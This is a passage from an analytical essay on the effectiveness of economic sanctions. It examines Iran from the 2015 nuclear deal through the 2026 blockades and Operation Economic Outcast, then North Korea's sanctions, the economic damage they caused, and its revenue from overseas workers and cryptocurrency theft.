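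The agreement is good evidence that sanctions helped change Iran's nuclear policy. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, and the main thing it got in return was relief from sanctions. The timing also suggests that sanctions mattered, since Iran had expanded its programme through four rounds of UN sanctions but accepted limits less than two years after the measures against its oil income. Whether the sanctions would have been enough without other changes is still disputed.

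*The Iran nuclear deal* (2015), a commentary published by the London School of Economics, attributes much of the agreement to Iranian politics. Rouhani's victory ended the hardliners' control of all the main state institutions, and conservatives had been split since 2009. In this account, Ayatollah Khamenei, the Supreme Leader, had long opposed concessions and accepted them in 2015 largely for domestic reasons. But the election cannot explain why serious talks began. ABC News (2013) reported that American officials had been meeting Iranians in secret since March 2013, three months before the vote. The election was also partly linked to the sanctions, because the state of the economy helped Rouhani win, and both the sanctions and Iran's own mismanagement had damaged the economy.

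A more damaging objection is that the United States changed its position first. The LSE commentary asks why, if sanctions were so effective, Washington and its partners felt compelled to accept enrichment. Iran's programme had grown quickly under sanctions. It had more than 9,000 centrifuges running and another 9,000 installed, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2015). By January 2013 Iran would have needed 8 to 12 weeks to produce enough material for a bomb, according to an account published by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. In that account, Obama realised that Iran could have a nuclear option before sanctions broke its economy, so he sent officials to Oman to offer to accept enrichment if Iran accepted strict limits on it.

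Both publications opposed the pressure campaign, so their account of Obama's reasoning calls for some caution, but the final terms are consistent with it. When formal talks resumed in October 2013, Iran asked whether the other side still insisted on the Security Council's demands or would accept limited enrichment (MERIP's *Learning from the Past in the Iranian Nuclear Dispute* (2014)), and the breakthrough came within weeks.

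The timing of Iran's agreement to talk is a less convincing argument against the sanctions. The National Interest's *5 Lessons from Getting Iran to the Table* points out that Iran agreed to talks in January 2012, nearly two weeks before the EU adopted its oil embargo, and after the United States and the EU had stopped insisting that it suspend enrichment first. But Obama had already signed the law against Iran's central bank by then, and a threat can work before anyone carries it out. Agreeing to meet was also not much of a concession, and five rounds of talks in 2012 and 2013 produced no breakthrough.

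The bargaining condition, p × L > V, shows how both changes could have been necessary. Suppose the oil sanctions did Iran's rulers 100 units of harm and they saw an even chance that conceding would bring lasting relief. Conceding was then worth 50 to them. They should refuse to give up all enrichment if they valued it at 80, but accept limits if they valued what they would lose at 40. If the sanctions had stayed at their earlier level and done only 30 units of harm, conceding would have been worth 15, and the rulers would have refused even the limits.

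The numbers are invented, and the historical record can't settle the question. The United States demanded an end to enrichment, first under light sanctions and then under heavy ones, without success. With heavy sanctions still in place, it then offered to accept limited enrichment and got an agreement. It never made that offer under light sanctions, so nobody knows whether Iran would have accepted it without the oil measures.

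Some critics think relief came too soon. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca, a record of debates in Canada's Parliament, said that Iran had been four to six months from a balance-of-payments crisis in 2013 and that Obama had thrown away his leverage. The evidence for an imminent collapse is mixed. Inflation fell from about 45 percent in July 2013 to under 30 percent in December, before any relief began. The IMF credited tighter central bank lending and a stronger rial, among other things. But hopes for a deal had helped the rial, so a breakdown in talks could have reversed some of that improvement. Waiting was also risky if Iran was only two or three months from having enough material for a bomb.

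Iran was also under pressure that was not financial. The United States had attacked its oil and gas industry with computer malware in 2012, according to Common Dreams, and a former Obama official quoted by NIAC thought the two countries were heading towards "some sort of military conflict". Iran's leaders presumably saw that risk too. The agreement is therefore good evidence that severe financial pressure can help win a limited concession, but weaker evidence that it can do so without a threat of force.

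### Why the pressure could work

The sanctions affected an unusually large share of Iran's oil sales. The EU, China, Japan, India, South Korea and Turkey had bought 89 percent of Iran's oil in 2011, and all of them cut their purchases. China, the largest customer, cut least, by 24 percent. Access to the American financial system was worth more to these buyers than trade with Iran, and they could buy oil elsewhere. Russia, by contrast, made up for the loss of its European customers by selling more oil to India and China, and Washington wanted that oil to keep flowing at the time.

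By 2013 Iran's rulers could also accept the demand and stay in power. They did not have to give up their missiles or their allies, and limited enrichment allowed them to say that they had defended the country's rights.

The offer of relief was fairly credible, though far from certain. Obama could suspend the sanctions on payments to Iran's central bank for 120 days at a time, but only Congress could repeal them. In July 2013 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to tighten the sanctions, and after the interim deal Obama had to threaten to veto another bill in the Senate. The interim deal reduced the risk to Iran by releasing the trapped money in instalments of $700 million a month. If the United States had stopped the instalments, Iran could have resumed enriching to 20 percent.

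The final agreement put more of the risk on Iran. Before the sanctions ended, international inspectors had to certify that Iran had removed most of its uranium and disabled the reactor, and a "snap-back" procedure would automatically restore the sanctions if Iran broke the terms (University of Notre Dame). Iran had no equally quick way to recover what it had given up.

Sanctions relief began in January 2016, but its benefits outside the oil industry were disappointing. Iran's economy grew by 7.4 percent in the first half of 2016/17, but the non-oil economy grew by only 0.9 percent, according to the IMF (2017), which cited continued difficulty getting finance and weaknesses in Iran's own banks. Laudati and Pesaran note that many global banks and companies still hesitated to deal with Iran, partly because some American sanctions remained. The governments had kept their promise to lift sanctions,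 but they could not make private banks return. In 2018 the United States left the agreement.

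## Iran, 2018 to 2026: sanctions without and then with a naval blockade

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. For the next seven years, American pressure on Iran was mainly financial. Bombing followed in June 2025, a much larger war in February 2026 and a naval blockade that April. Iran is the best available case for studying what force adds to financial sanctions because the target and its main customer stayed the same throughout.

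### Maximum pressure without allies

The Trump administration restored the American sanctions in August and November 2018 under a policy it called "maximum pressure". The sanctions included penalties on foreign banks and companies that dealt in Iranian oil. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had already published twelve demands. Iran was to stop enriching uranium altogether, which it had refused to do before 2015. It was also to stop spreading ballistic missiles, end its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah and pull its forces out of Syria.

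Britain, France and Germany stayed in the agreement, and the EU forbade its companies to comply with the American sanctions. Most large companies complied anyway, because they had more to lose in America than in Iran. The three governments also set up a company, INSTEX, through which European firms could trade with Iran without sending money into or out of the country. INSTEX completed its first transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020 and never handled oil.

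Washington at first exempted eight buyers of Iranian oil, including China and India, from its sanctions, but ended the exemptions in May 2019. Iran's crude exports fell by more than 80 percent, from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to fewer than 500,000 by late 2019. They had fallen by 57 percent between 2011 and the end of 2013, a period in which Europe imposed its own embargo. The United States could therefore stop most of Iran's oil trade without its allies' consent, at least while American oil production was rising fast enough to replace the lost Iranian supply.

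The bigger loss produced no agreement. Iran observed the 2015 limits for another year, then began breaking them one step at a time.

The bargaining condition suggests why. Suppose again that sanctions did Iran's rulers 100 units of harm, and that in 2013 they saw a 50 percent chance of lasting relief and valued what they had to give up at 40. Conceding was then worthwhile, because the expected relief was worth 50. By 2018 they had watched an American president withdraw relief after Iran had made the concessions agreed in exchange for it. Suppose they now put the chance of lasting relief at 20 percent and valued enrichment, the missiles and the allies together at 150. Sanctions would have to do 750 units of harm before conceding became worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but Washington had lengthened its list of demands and made its promise of relief less credible, and each change made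 refusal more likely.

### How the oil found buyers again

Iran's exports recovered because Iran found customers whom the United States could hardly threaten. Most were small independent Chinese refineries, which oil traders call teapots, and many of these were in Shandong province.

In a typical sale, a tanker loads at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and switches off the radio signal that reports its position. Off Malaysia, it pumps the oil into a second ship, which delivers it to Shandong with papers that give another country of origin. The refinery pays a middleman in yuan through a small bank. Nobody in this chain needs a dollar account or a European insurer. As a result of this trade, Chinese customs figures showed far more crude arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia produces.

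Secondary sanctions do little to deter a teapot refinery. Suppose one buys 100,000 barrels a day at a discount of $5 a barrel, saving about $180 million a year. If being sanctioned by the United States would cost it $100 million in lost business, it should buy the oil even if it is certain to be punished. The imaginary bank in Istanbul, by contrast, would have risked losing $5 billion to earn $20 million a year from Russian payments.

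Lax enforcement under the Biden administration, which supporters of maximum pressure blame for the recovery, probably did help Iran. But exports stayed high after Trump restored the campaign in February 2025 and his Treasury sanctioned individual teapot refineries and port terminals as well as ships. Iran exported nearly 650 million barrels of crude in the year through April 2026, most of it to China, according to tanker-tracking data in Bloomberg's *Iran’s Main Oil Terminals Remain Empty as US Blockade Bites* (2026). That is about 1.8 million barrels a day, two thirds more than Iran was selling when it accepted the interim deal in 2013. The restored campaign was in force for that whole year, although Iran was also at war in the last two months.

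Iran gained less than its export volume suggests, because it sold its oil at a discount, middlemen took a share, and much of the money could be spent only in China. But its exports remained far above zero, the campaign's target.

### Enrichment and the return of UN sanctions

The 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent. Iran resumed enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent that April, a level at which most of the work of making bomb material is done. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors.

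Over seven years of financial pressure, Iran moved further from meeting the main American demand. The sanctions may not have caused all of this. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent just after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant, for which it blamed Israel. If it expected to bargain, it also had reason to build up a stockpile that it could trade for sanctions relief.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. This military attrition wrecked much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but Iran did not agree to give up enrichment afterwards.

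Britain, France and Germany then used the "snap-back" procedure in the 2015 agreement. They gave notice on 28 August 2025, and a month later the old UN arms embargo, restrictions on missile work and asset freezes returned, along with the Security Council's demand that Iran suspend enrichment. China and Russia declared the step legally void. The UN sanctions had never banned purchases of Iranian oil, and Bloomberg's export figures show that it kept flowing to China.

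### War, a waiver and the first blockade

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region. It also attacked and threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and traffic there nearly stopped. In peacetime, a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas trade passes through the strait.

Washington responded to the jump in oil prices by temporarily waiving its sanctions on some Iranian oil, which helped Iran's customers buy from it even though the United States was at war with Iran. Washington licensed Russian oil at sea that spring for the same reason.

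The two sides stopped most of the fighting on 8 April. On 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports, stopping ships that carried Iranian oil weeks after Washington had licensed it.

A naval blockade can stop Iranian oil from reaching buyers that bank penalties can't deter. A teapot refinery in Shandong may have nothing in America to lose, but its cargo has to leave the Persian Gulf by ship, and a destroyer can stop that ship regardless of who owns it or how the buyer pays. The blockade also covered imports. On 26 April the destroyer USS Rafael Peralta enforced it against the tanker *Stream*, which was trying to reach an Iranian port.

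Some tankers got past the first blockade in its early weeks, and Iran kept loading crude every month until September, according to vessel-tracking estimates in Bloomberg's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026). Iran also had oil already afloat in Asian waters, which the warships off its coast could not stop. A cargo that left Kharg before the blockade might reach a buyer in China weeks later and bring in money later still. Measures based on ships leaving port therefore show the pressure before it reaches Iran's budget.

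### The June memorandum

On 17 June the two presidents signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, with 60 days to negotiate a final deal. Sim (2026) quotes its first points in *The US and Iran publish their official agreement. Here's what's in it*, and Xinhua's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) summarises the rest from the version Iran published.

| | At once | In the final deal |
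|---|---|---|
| Iran | Safe passage through Hormuz, free of charge for 60 days; no change to its nuclear programme | Dilution of its enriched uranium, at a minimum, under IAEA supervision; talks on enrichment |
| United States | A start to lifting the blockade; waivers for Iranian oil sales, including banking and insurance; no new sanctions | An end to all sanctions; withdrawal of forces from near Iran; a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction |

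The United States also committed to making Iran's frozen funds available, through a procedure the two sides had yet to agree on. The funds might total $100 billion, according to ABC News' *Key takeaways from the 14-point memorandum of understanding between US, Iran* (2026), and American officials said their release would depend on Iran's compliance.

The promise on uranium was the closest Iran came to a nuclear concession in 2026. One American official, speaking to ABC News, called it "a major, major win". It would have been a substantial concession if Iran had carried it out, since the stockpile was the main part of the programme left after two rounds of bombing. But the method and timetable were left to the final deal. Iran also said, as it has for decades, that it would not build a nuclear weapon, and it agreed only to talk about enrichment.

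American concessions took effect sooner than Iran's. The Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called the immediate freedom to sell oil a major concession from Washington. Iran's only immediate concession, a partial reopening of the strait, reversed a step it had taken during the war. Sanctions relief clearly mattered a lot to Tehran, but so did the end of the bombing and the blockade, and the United States badly wanted the strait open. Under Pape's rule about timing, financial sanctions would get very little of the credit for this memorandum.

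The deal lasted about three weeks. Iran struck three commercial ships on 6 and 7 July, and Trump declared the ceasefire "over" on 8 July, according to *U.S. Military to Reinstate Naval Blockade Against Iran* (Mendoza, 2026). *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships* (Gambrell, 2026) reports that the ships had been using a route near Oman that the US military oversaw and Iran did not control. The United States resumed the blockade and began a new wave of air strikes on 14 July, Washington time. By then it had at least 19 warships in the Arabian Sea, including two aircraft carriers. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal.

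### Operation Economic Outcast

On 24 August the Treasury launched a new financial campaign, Operation Economic Outcast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to "block every potential source of revenue" for Iran's government and the Revolutionary Guards. He also promised that anyone who laundered money for Iran would lose access to the dollar system.

The U.S. Treasury gave its own account of the results on 2 December, in *100 Days of Operation Economic Outcast*. EconoTimes' *US Treasury says Iran has stopped loading oil since August* (2026) reports the Treasury's statement that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August and had sold everything it had afloat outside the blockade. The Treasury had sanctioned more than 280 targets under the operation, and over 1,700 since February 2025. It said the rial had fallen by more than 60 percent in less than a year, to a record low of about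 3 million to the dollar in late November, which implies a rate of 1.2 million or less before the fall began.

Much of the fall in the rial could have happened without the operation. The Treasury's period of "less than a year" includes the war, the closure of the strait and two blockades, all of which gave Iranians reason to want dollars. The operation existed for only the last three months of that period.

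American officials had long pressed foreign governments to close Iranian banks, and several governments acted within the same three months. The Treasury says that Türkiye took over Golden Global Investment Bank after the United States sanctioned it, and revoked the licence of Iran's Bank Mellat in September. Lebanon revoked Bank Saderat's licence in October. The United Arab Emirates restricted the local branches of Bank Melli, and its central bank began examining Banque Misr UAE after Washington proposed a rule against that bank. In November the British arm of Bank Sepah collapsed. The governments' actions suggest that the threat of losing access to dollars is still strong, but Iran had also been firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours, so some of them may have needed little persuading.

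The Treasury also listed truck queues among the campaign's results. It counted 2,300 trucks stranded at a crossing into Afghanistan in early November, and more than 4,000 waiting at three crossings on the Turkish border. But such queues are also to be expected when a navy closes a country's ports and traders turn to the roads.

### What the ships show

Independent tanker data support the Treasury's main claim, though some dates differ. Bloomberg combined ship-tracking signals with European Union satellite images and found no tankers at Kharg's crude terminals between late August and mid-October. The longest gap between images was three days, and filling a very large tanker takes one to two days, so Bloomberg could have missed a few secret loadings but not a steady trade.

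The data firm Windward, cited in MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026), puts the last visible loading on 17 September, more than three weeks after the Treasury's date. Windward infers loading from how deep a ship sits in the water, and crews enter that figure by hand, so the later date may reflect a late entry. The difference matters little because Windward saw only seven tankers load between 27 July and 17 September. They took on almost 6 million barrels, or 113,000 a day, about 6 percent of Iran's previous rate of exports.

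Windward found about 9.6 million barrels of oil aboard Iran-linked tankers outside the Gulf at the end of October, equal to only about five days of Iran's earlier exports. The Treasury says none was left at sea by December. Both can be true, because most of the oil Windward counted was already on its way to China.

Iran still had tankers available in late October. Those that Windward could see inside the Gulf had room for nearly 24 million barrels, but none was loading. Windward suggests that Iran may have been filling storage tanks on shore, loading in secret or shutting down wells. Shutting down wells would be the most serious, because it can damage them and makes restarting slow and expensive.

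Fereidun Fesharaki of the consultancy FGE NexantECA told Bloomberg in early November that 200,000 to 300,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day were still reaching the market through Iraq, perhaps a seventh of the earlier flow. About 11 ships carrying Iranian liquefied petroleum gas had also got through, according to United Against Nuclear Iran (UANI), an American advocacy group that tracks tankers. Fesharaki predicted that by the end of November the Iranians would be "starving because there will be no money coming in."

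### What Iran had conceded by December

Iran had not given way by the end of November. Bloomberg reported early that month that the economic pain had not yet led Tehran to make major concessions, and Fesharaki thought the two sides were further apart than before the June memorandum. Talks mediated by Qatar ended without a breakthrough (The Jerusalem Post, *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal*).

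Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in Doha on 5 December that talks could resume once Iran was confident that Washington was serious, and that Iran's plan to reopen the strait and stop the fighting was still on offer (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). Iran also wanted any interim deal to include an end to the war in Lebanon, according to Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026). The June memorandum already contained such a clause, and Iran's other demands matched it too, so after nearly five months of renewed blockade Iran was asking for roughly what it had been promised in June.

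In an interview published the same day, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, Ali Azmaei, said the strait remained closed and "the U.S. naval blockade will be broken." Iran's leaders do admit the damage. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 21 November that the country was in a "silent" economic war that was "no easy battle", according to an Al Jazeera article carried in Dominican Republic Post's *Trump’s Operation Economic Outcast at 100 days* (2026).

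American officials claimed no Iranian concession either. Bessent said the campaign would continue until Iran understood that it would never be allowed a nuclear weapon, and Newsroom America's *Treasury Marks 100 Days of 'Operation Economic Outcast'* (2026) quotes him on the harm to Iran's oil trade, currency and banks. If Iran had agreed to give up its uranium, the Treasury would surely have mentioned that first.

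It is too early to call the campaign a failure. Payments lag behind cargoes, so Iran may have felt the full loss of oil income for only weeks. In the earlier episode, almost two years passed between the law against Iran's central bank and the interim deal. But delay also puts pressure on the sender. Fesharaki thought the Republicans' heavy losses in the November midterms had made Trump look weak in Tehran, which gives Iran more reason to wait.

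### What the pressure cost the sender

When Washington restored the blockade, the Revolutionary Guards replied that oil and gas would leave the region "either for everyone or for no one", and then tried to carry out the threat. British naval alerts recorded 15 ships targeted in and around the strait in August, 18 in September and 25 in the first two weeks of October. By the end of November the International Maritime Organization had confirmed at least 147 incidents that damaged vessels, and 26 deaths, since the war began (Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026)).

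Azmaei said that traffic through the strait had dropped from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day, but export figures suggest that trade fell much less. Preliminary data from the firm Vortexa show that Iran's neighbours exported 18.4 million barrels a day of crude and fuels in November, 83 percent of the pre-war average. Some of that oil leaves from ports outside the strait, and many tankers hide their movements, so a count of visible ships in the strait would miss a lot of it.

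The missing 17 percent is still nearly 4 million barrels a day, more than twice what the blockade took from Iran. Chinese refineries that had relied on Iranian crude also had to compete for other supplies and for ships to carry them, which raised oil prices and freight rates further.

Iran lost sales of roughly 1.5 million barrels a day, after allowing for the route through Iraq. At $70 a barrel, that is about $105 million a day. Americans use roughly 20 million barrels a day, so if the crisis adds $10 to the price of a barrel, they pay about $200 million a day more. Iran's loss is perhaps a tenth of its economy, while the extra American spending is about a quarter of one percent of the US economy, and much of it goes to American oil producers. But the higher price is still a political problem for the American government, because drivers vote and the producers' profits don't make them any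 happier about paying more.

The oil price also responded to the threat of further force. Trump's repeated threats to attack Iran again helped push it to a six-month high in October. After the midterms he was more restrained, and the benchmark price fell by about 15 percent in a week. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then argued that the economic pressure was "so devastating" that major combat was no longer needed. That pressure included a fleet off Iran's coast, so it was not coercion by money alone.

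### Separating the blockade from the banks

The dates indicate that the blockade stopped the oil. UANI reported in October that no tanker carrying Iranian crude had left Iran's waters since the middle of July, when the blockade resumed. Operation Economic Outcast began about six weeks later. Older sanctions were in force during those six weeks, but Iran had shipped 1.8 million barrels a day under the same kind of sanctions before. The Treasury itself dates Iran's last loading to a day after the operation's launch, which is too soon for new pressure on banks to have caused the halt. Mohammad Farzanegan, an economist quoted by Al Jazeera, also considers the blockade central to the damage.

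Financial measures could still have added pressure that warships could not, because they made it harder for Iran to collect money for oil it had already sold, move its savings and pay for goods that came by road. The Treasury says Iran is having trouble collecting its oil revenue, though it blames corruption among Iran's middlemen as well as sanctions. No independent figures show how much money Iran has lost this way.

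The effects of the blockade and the oil sanctions are hard to separate in the month from mid-June to mid-July, because Washington ended the blockade and waived the sanctions together. The revival of exports in early July could be due to either change.

Measured by crude exports, harm and concession have not moved together over the whole period since 2013:

| Period | Crude exports, barrels a day | Main American demand | Iran's response |
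|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 1.07 million | Limits on enrichment | Accepted |
| Late 2019 | Under 500,000 | No enrichment; curbs on missiles and allies | Exceeded the 2015 limits |
| Year to April 2026 | 1.8 million | No enrichment | Refused |
| September and October 2026 | None by tanker | Nuclear concessions and an open strait | No major concession |

Iran conceded the most when its oil exports were more than twice their late-2019 level and the demand was one its rulers could accept. Other things also changed, including the rulers' trust in American promises. In 2026, Iran was also at war and could use the strait to hurt its opponent. Four rows are too few to separate these causes, but they are evidence against the idea that it refused in 2019 only because the United States had not cut Iran's oil exports enough.

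No one has tried Outcast's pressure on banks without a naval blockade. It might have worked better than the 2018 campaign, since Türkiye and Lebanon closed Iranian banks that had survived years of American sanctions. But China's teapot refineries would still have wanted cheap oil, and Iran could have shipped it to them.

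## North Korea: sanctions on a state that trades very little

Russia and Iran had large oil exports when they came under sanctions, but North Korea has little foreign trade or finance to cut off. Its economy produced about $29 billion in 2025, roughly what Russia earns from oil exports in two months, and foreign banks largely stopped lending to it after it defaulted on its debts decades ago. But small sums matter to a country this poor, and it depends on one neighbour, China, for more than 90% of its recorded trade. Sanctions have done it real harm but have not stopped it from building a nuclear arsenal.

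### One bank in Macau

In September 2005 the US Treasury declared Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern". Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury do this without a trial if it sees reasonable grounds, and then bar American banks from holding accounts for the foreign bank. The Treasury alleged that Banco Delta Asia had made several multi-million-dollar transfers connected with crime for a North Korean front company. It published only a proposed ban alongside its *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005), and did not make the ban final until March 2007.

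The proposal alone caused a run on the bank, and Macau's government took over its management. The authorities froze 50 North Korean accounts worth $24 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*. Other banks in Asia and Europe then dropped North Korean customers, including lawful traders, because no bank wanted to be named next.

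Some American officials saw this as a model. The Treasury had needed no UN vote or help from allies, and the bank it named was too small for its troubles to hurt anyone important. Foreign banks, afraid of being targeted too, cut their own ties with North Korea. From 2010, American laws that threatened foreign banks dealing with Iran relied on the same fear.

The method also worked whether or not the charges were sound. *Banco Delta Asia, North Korea's Frozen Funds* (McGlynn, 2007) disputes the charges, and the bank fought them for more than a decade. The United States lifted the measure in August 2020 after settling a lawsuit (NK News, *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering*).

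North Korea's reaction was less encouraging. Four days after the Treasury's announcement, it promised in six-country talks to abandon its nuclear weapons. It then boycotted the talks for more than a year over the freeze, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. backs release of N. Korea funds*, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. In February 2007 it agreed to shut its Yongbyon reactor, which makes plutonium, but refused to carry out the agreement until it had the money back.

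Returning $25 million was surprisingly difficult. In March the US Treasury backed a plan to send it to a Bank of China account in Beijing for education and humanitarian programmes, the Los Angeles Times' *Frozen funds to be released to North Korea* reported. The Bank of China, which had American accounts, refused because the Treasury had kept its rule against Banco Delta Asia and it did not want to handle money from there. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank passed the money to a commercial bank in Russia's far east. North Korea shut the reactor the next month.

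Klingner (2007) argued in *Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands* that tying the money to the nuclear talks had set a dangerous precedent. He had a point, because the United States used up its leverage to get part of what North Korea had already promised in 2005. The freeze clearly hurt, or North Korea would not have made such an issue of $25 million. But North Korea carried out a nuclear test during the freeze and then shut down a reactor that it could restart, so the episode is much better evidence that the Treasury can make banks comply than that it can make a government comply.

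### The trade bans of 2016 and 2017

For the first ten years, UN sanctions on North Korea targeted weapons, military organisations and the elite's money, and North Korea found ways around them. Between March 2016 and December 2017, after further nuclear and missile tests, the Security Council adopted five resolutions aimed at the whole economy.

The UN Security Council banned North Korea's ten largest exports, including coal, iron ore, clothing and seafood. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) calculate in *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* that the bans covered 88 percent of the country's previous exports. The Council also restricted imports of machinery, metals, vehicles and fuel but allowed most food and cloth. It told every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

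Recorded trade in the banned goods fell almost to zero after 2018. The bans worked because China voted for them and at first largely applied them. Like the export controls on Russia, they did not depend on financial dominance. North Korea's exports had been worth about $3 billion a year, and the bans put roughly $2.6 billion of that at risk.

North Korea went on importing all the same. Its recorded trade deficit more than tripled, and economists can't fully explain how it paid.

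### Measuring the damage from space

North Korea publishes almost no economic statistics, so Kim and colleagues used satellite images of its lights at night instead. The satellite passes at about 1:30 in the morning, when most street lights outside Pyongyang are off, so much of the light probably comes from power stations and factories working night shifts.

To estimate which places the sanctions should have hurt most, Kim and colleagues used a South Korean institute's list of every company mentioned in two state newspapers, with its location and industry. They took frequent mentions as a sign of size and estimated the mix of industries in each of 174 counties. They then used the UN's list of banned goods to calculate each county's export exposure, roughly the share of its manufactured exports that the bans covered. Exposure was high in a county full of clothing factories and low in one that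 made furniture.

Finally, they compared the change in light between 2013 and 2019 across counties. In simplified form, they estimated

change in log light = constant − 0.287 × export exposure − 0.200 × input exposure

where input exposure measures how far a county's factories relied on banned imports. To turn light into output, they used Chinese counties of similar brightness and population density, where a 1 percent change in light goes with a change of 0.419 percent in GDP.

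Take a county with an export exposure of 73 percent and another with 39 percent. The gap is 34 percentage points, so the more exposed county's manufacturing output should have fallen further by

0.34 × 0.287 × 0.419 = 4.1 percent

Such a comparison can't measure the national loss, because a county that exports nothing still suffers when its customers elsewhere become poorer. Kim and colleagues therefore built a model of trade among the counties and with the outside world. In the model, the sanctions cut manufacturing output by 12.9 percent and the real income of manufacturing workers by 15.3 percent. The export bans alone account for about half of each loss.

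These are rough estimates. The effect of export exposure falls to a little over a third of its size once the calculation allows for each county's earlier brightness and other characteristics, and the effect of input exposure is statistically weak in the main comparison. The model also predicts the pattern across counties poorly. If the model were right and the data were clean, counties with a 1 percent larger predicted loss would on average have a 1 percent larger actual loss, but the loss measured from the lights is only about 0.2 percent larger. Bad data could explain some of this, and Kim and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong in places. South Korea's central bank used other methods and estimated that manufacturing fell 16.3 percent from 2017 to 2019, but that figure includes the effects of anything else that went wrong in those years.

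The rulers probably felt the loss less than other people did. Market prices from six cities show that goods under import sanctions became 38 percent more expensive on average, but Kim and colleagues found no such rise in Pyongyang, where the elite live. *Are economic sanctions against north korea effective?* (2021) found a similar pattern in the night lights of 25 cities. Growth slowed most in coal-mining towns and in inland cities without much industry, and only slightly in the capital. Lee's *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* (2016) found that even under the earlier, milder sanctions, Pyongyang and the trading towns near China had become brighter relative to the rest of the country. A 15 percent fall in factory workers' incomes may therefore have put little pressure on Kim Jong Un.

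### Monitoring after the Russian veto

A UN panel of experts used to investigate violations of the sanctions. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then firing North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The sanctions remained legally in force, but the UN no longer had investigators to report violations.

Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace the UN panel. Its first report, in May 2025, was about North Korea's military dealings with Russia, and later reports cover cybercrime and workers abroad. The team draws on its members' intelligence and on public sources. Its members all support the sanctions, so its findings carry less weight in Beijing and Moscow than a UN panel's would. However, it notified 35 countries before publishing its newest report and included the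 substantive new information they sent back.

### How North Korea earns money now

China is still North Korea's main outlet. A Seoul human rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) said that exports of coal and other banned minerals, shipped through China and Russia, had rebounded by June 2026. China also hosts most of the North Koreans who work abroad. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 work there and 15,000 to 30,000 work in Russia, where some build military drones. The North Korean state takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages. MSMT estimates that the programme brought in $450 million to $800 million in 2025, six years after the UN's deadline for sending these workers home.

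Cryptocurrency theft brings in more. Anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move its contents in minutes, without a correspondent bank's approval. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. Fortune (2026) reports that they had broken into the laptop of a developer at a company whose platform Bybit used, and stolen the developer's credentials. The security firm CrowdStrike put North Korean hackers' total for 2025 at $2.02 billion, 51 percent more than the year before. The US State Department also put it above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

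On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group that had robbed Bybit (Condon (2026), *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*). The amount stolen equals 22 percent of North Korea's 2025 GDP, according to Lee (2026), *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*. It brought North Korea's crypto thefts to $7.4 billion for the year and $12.8 billion since 2017, according to figures in TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

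Stealing the money is easier than spending it. Some of the money taken in the Binance theft was in stablecoins, whose issuers can disable tokens much as a bank freezes an account. These issuers and the managers of one network froze nearly $2.7 billion, but the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer. The FBI expected them to launder the money through automated trading services, which let users swap currencies without going through a company that could refuse them. North Korea also uses cryptocurrency directly to trade raw materials and weapons, according to the MSMT findings reported in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*.

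Russia has become North Korea's richest customer. One MSMT member reported that Russian ships carried as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024, according to Newsday. A separate open-source estimate, cited in the Kyiv Independent, is only 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds for a longer period, August 2023 to March 2025, so these counts are very rough. North Korea also sent more than 11,000 soldiers to Russia's Kursk region. Moscow is believed to have supplied air defence systems in return. Lee's article in The Korea Times gives an estimate of $22 billion for North Korea's foreign income from the war since 2022, though it is hard to know how much of this was money the state could spend freely.

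| | Period | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Exports that the UN banned | Each year before 2016 | $2.6 billion |
| Workers abroad | 2025 | $0.45–0.8 billion |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | 2025 | $2.0 billion |
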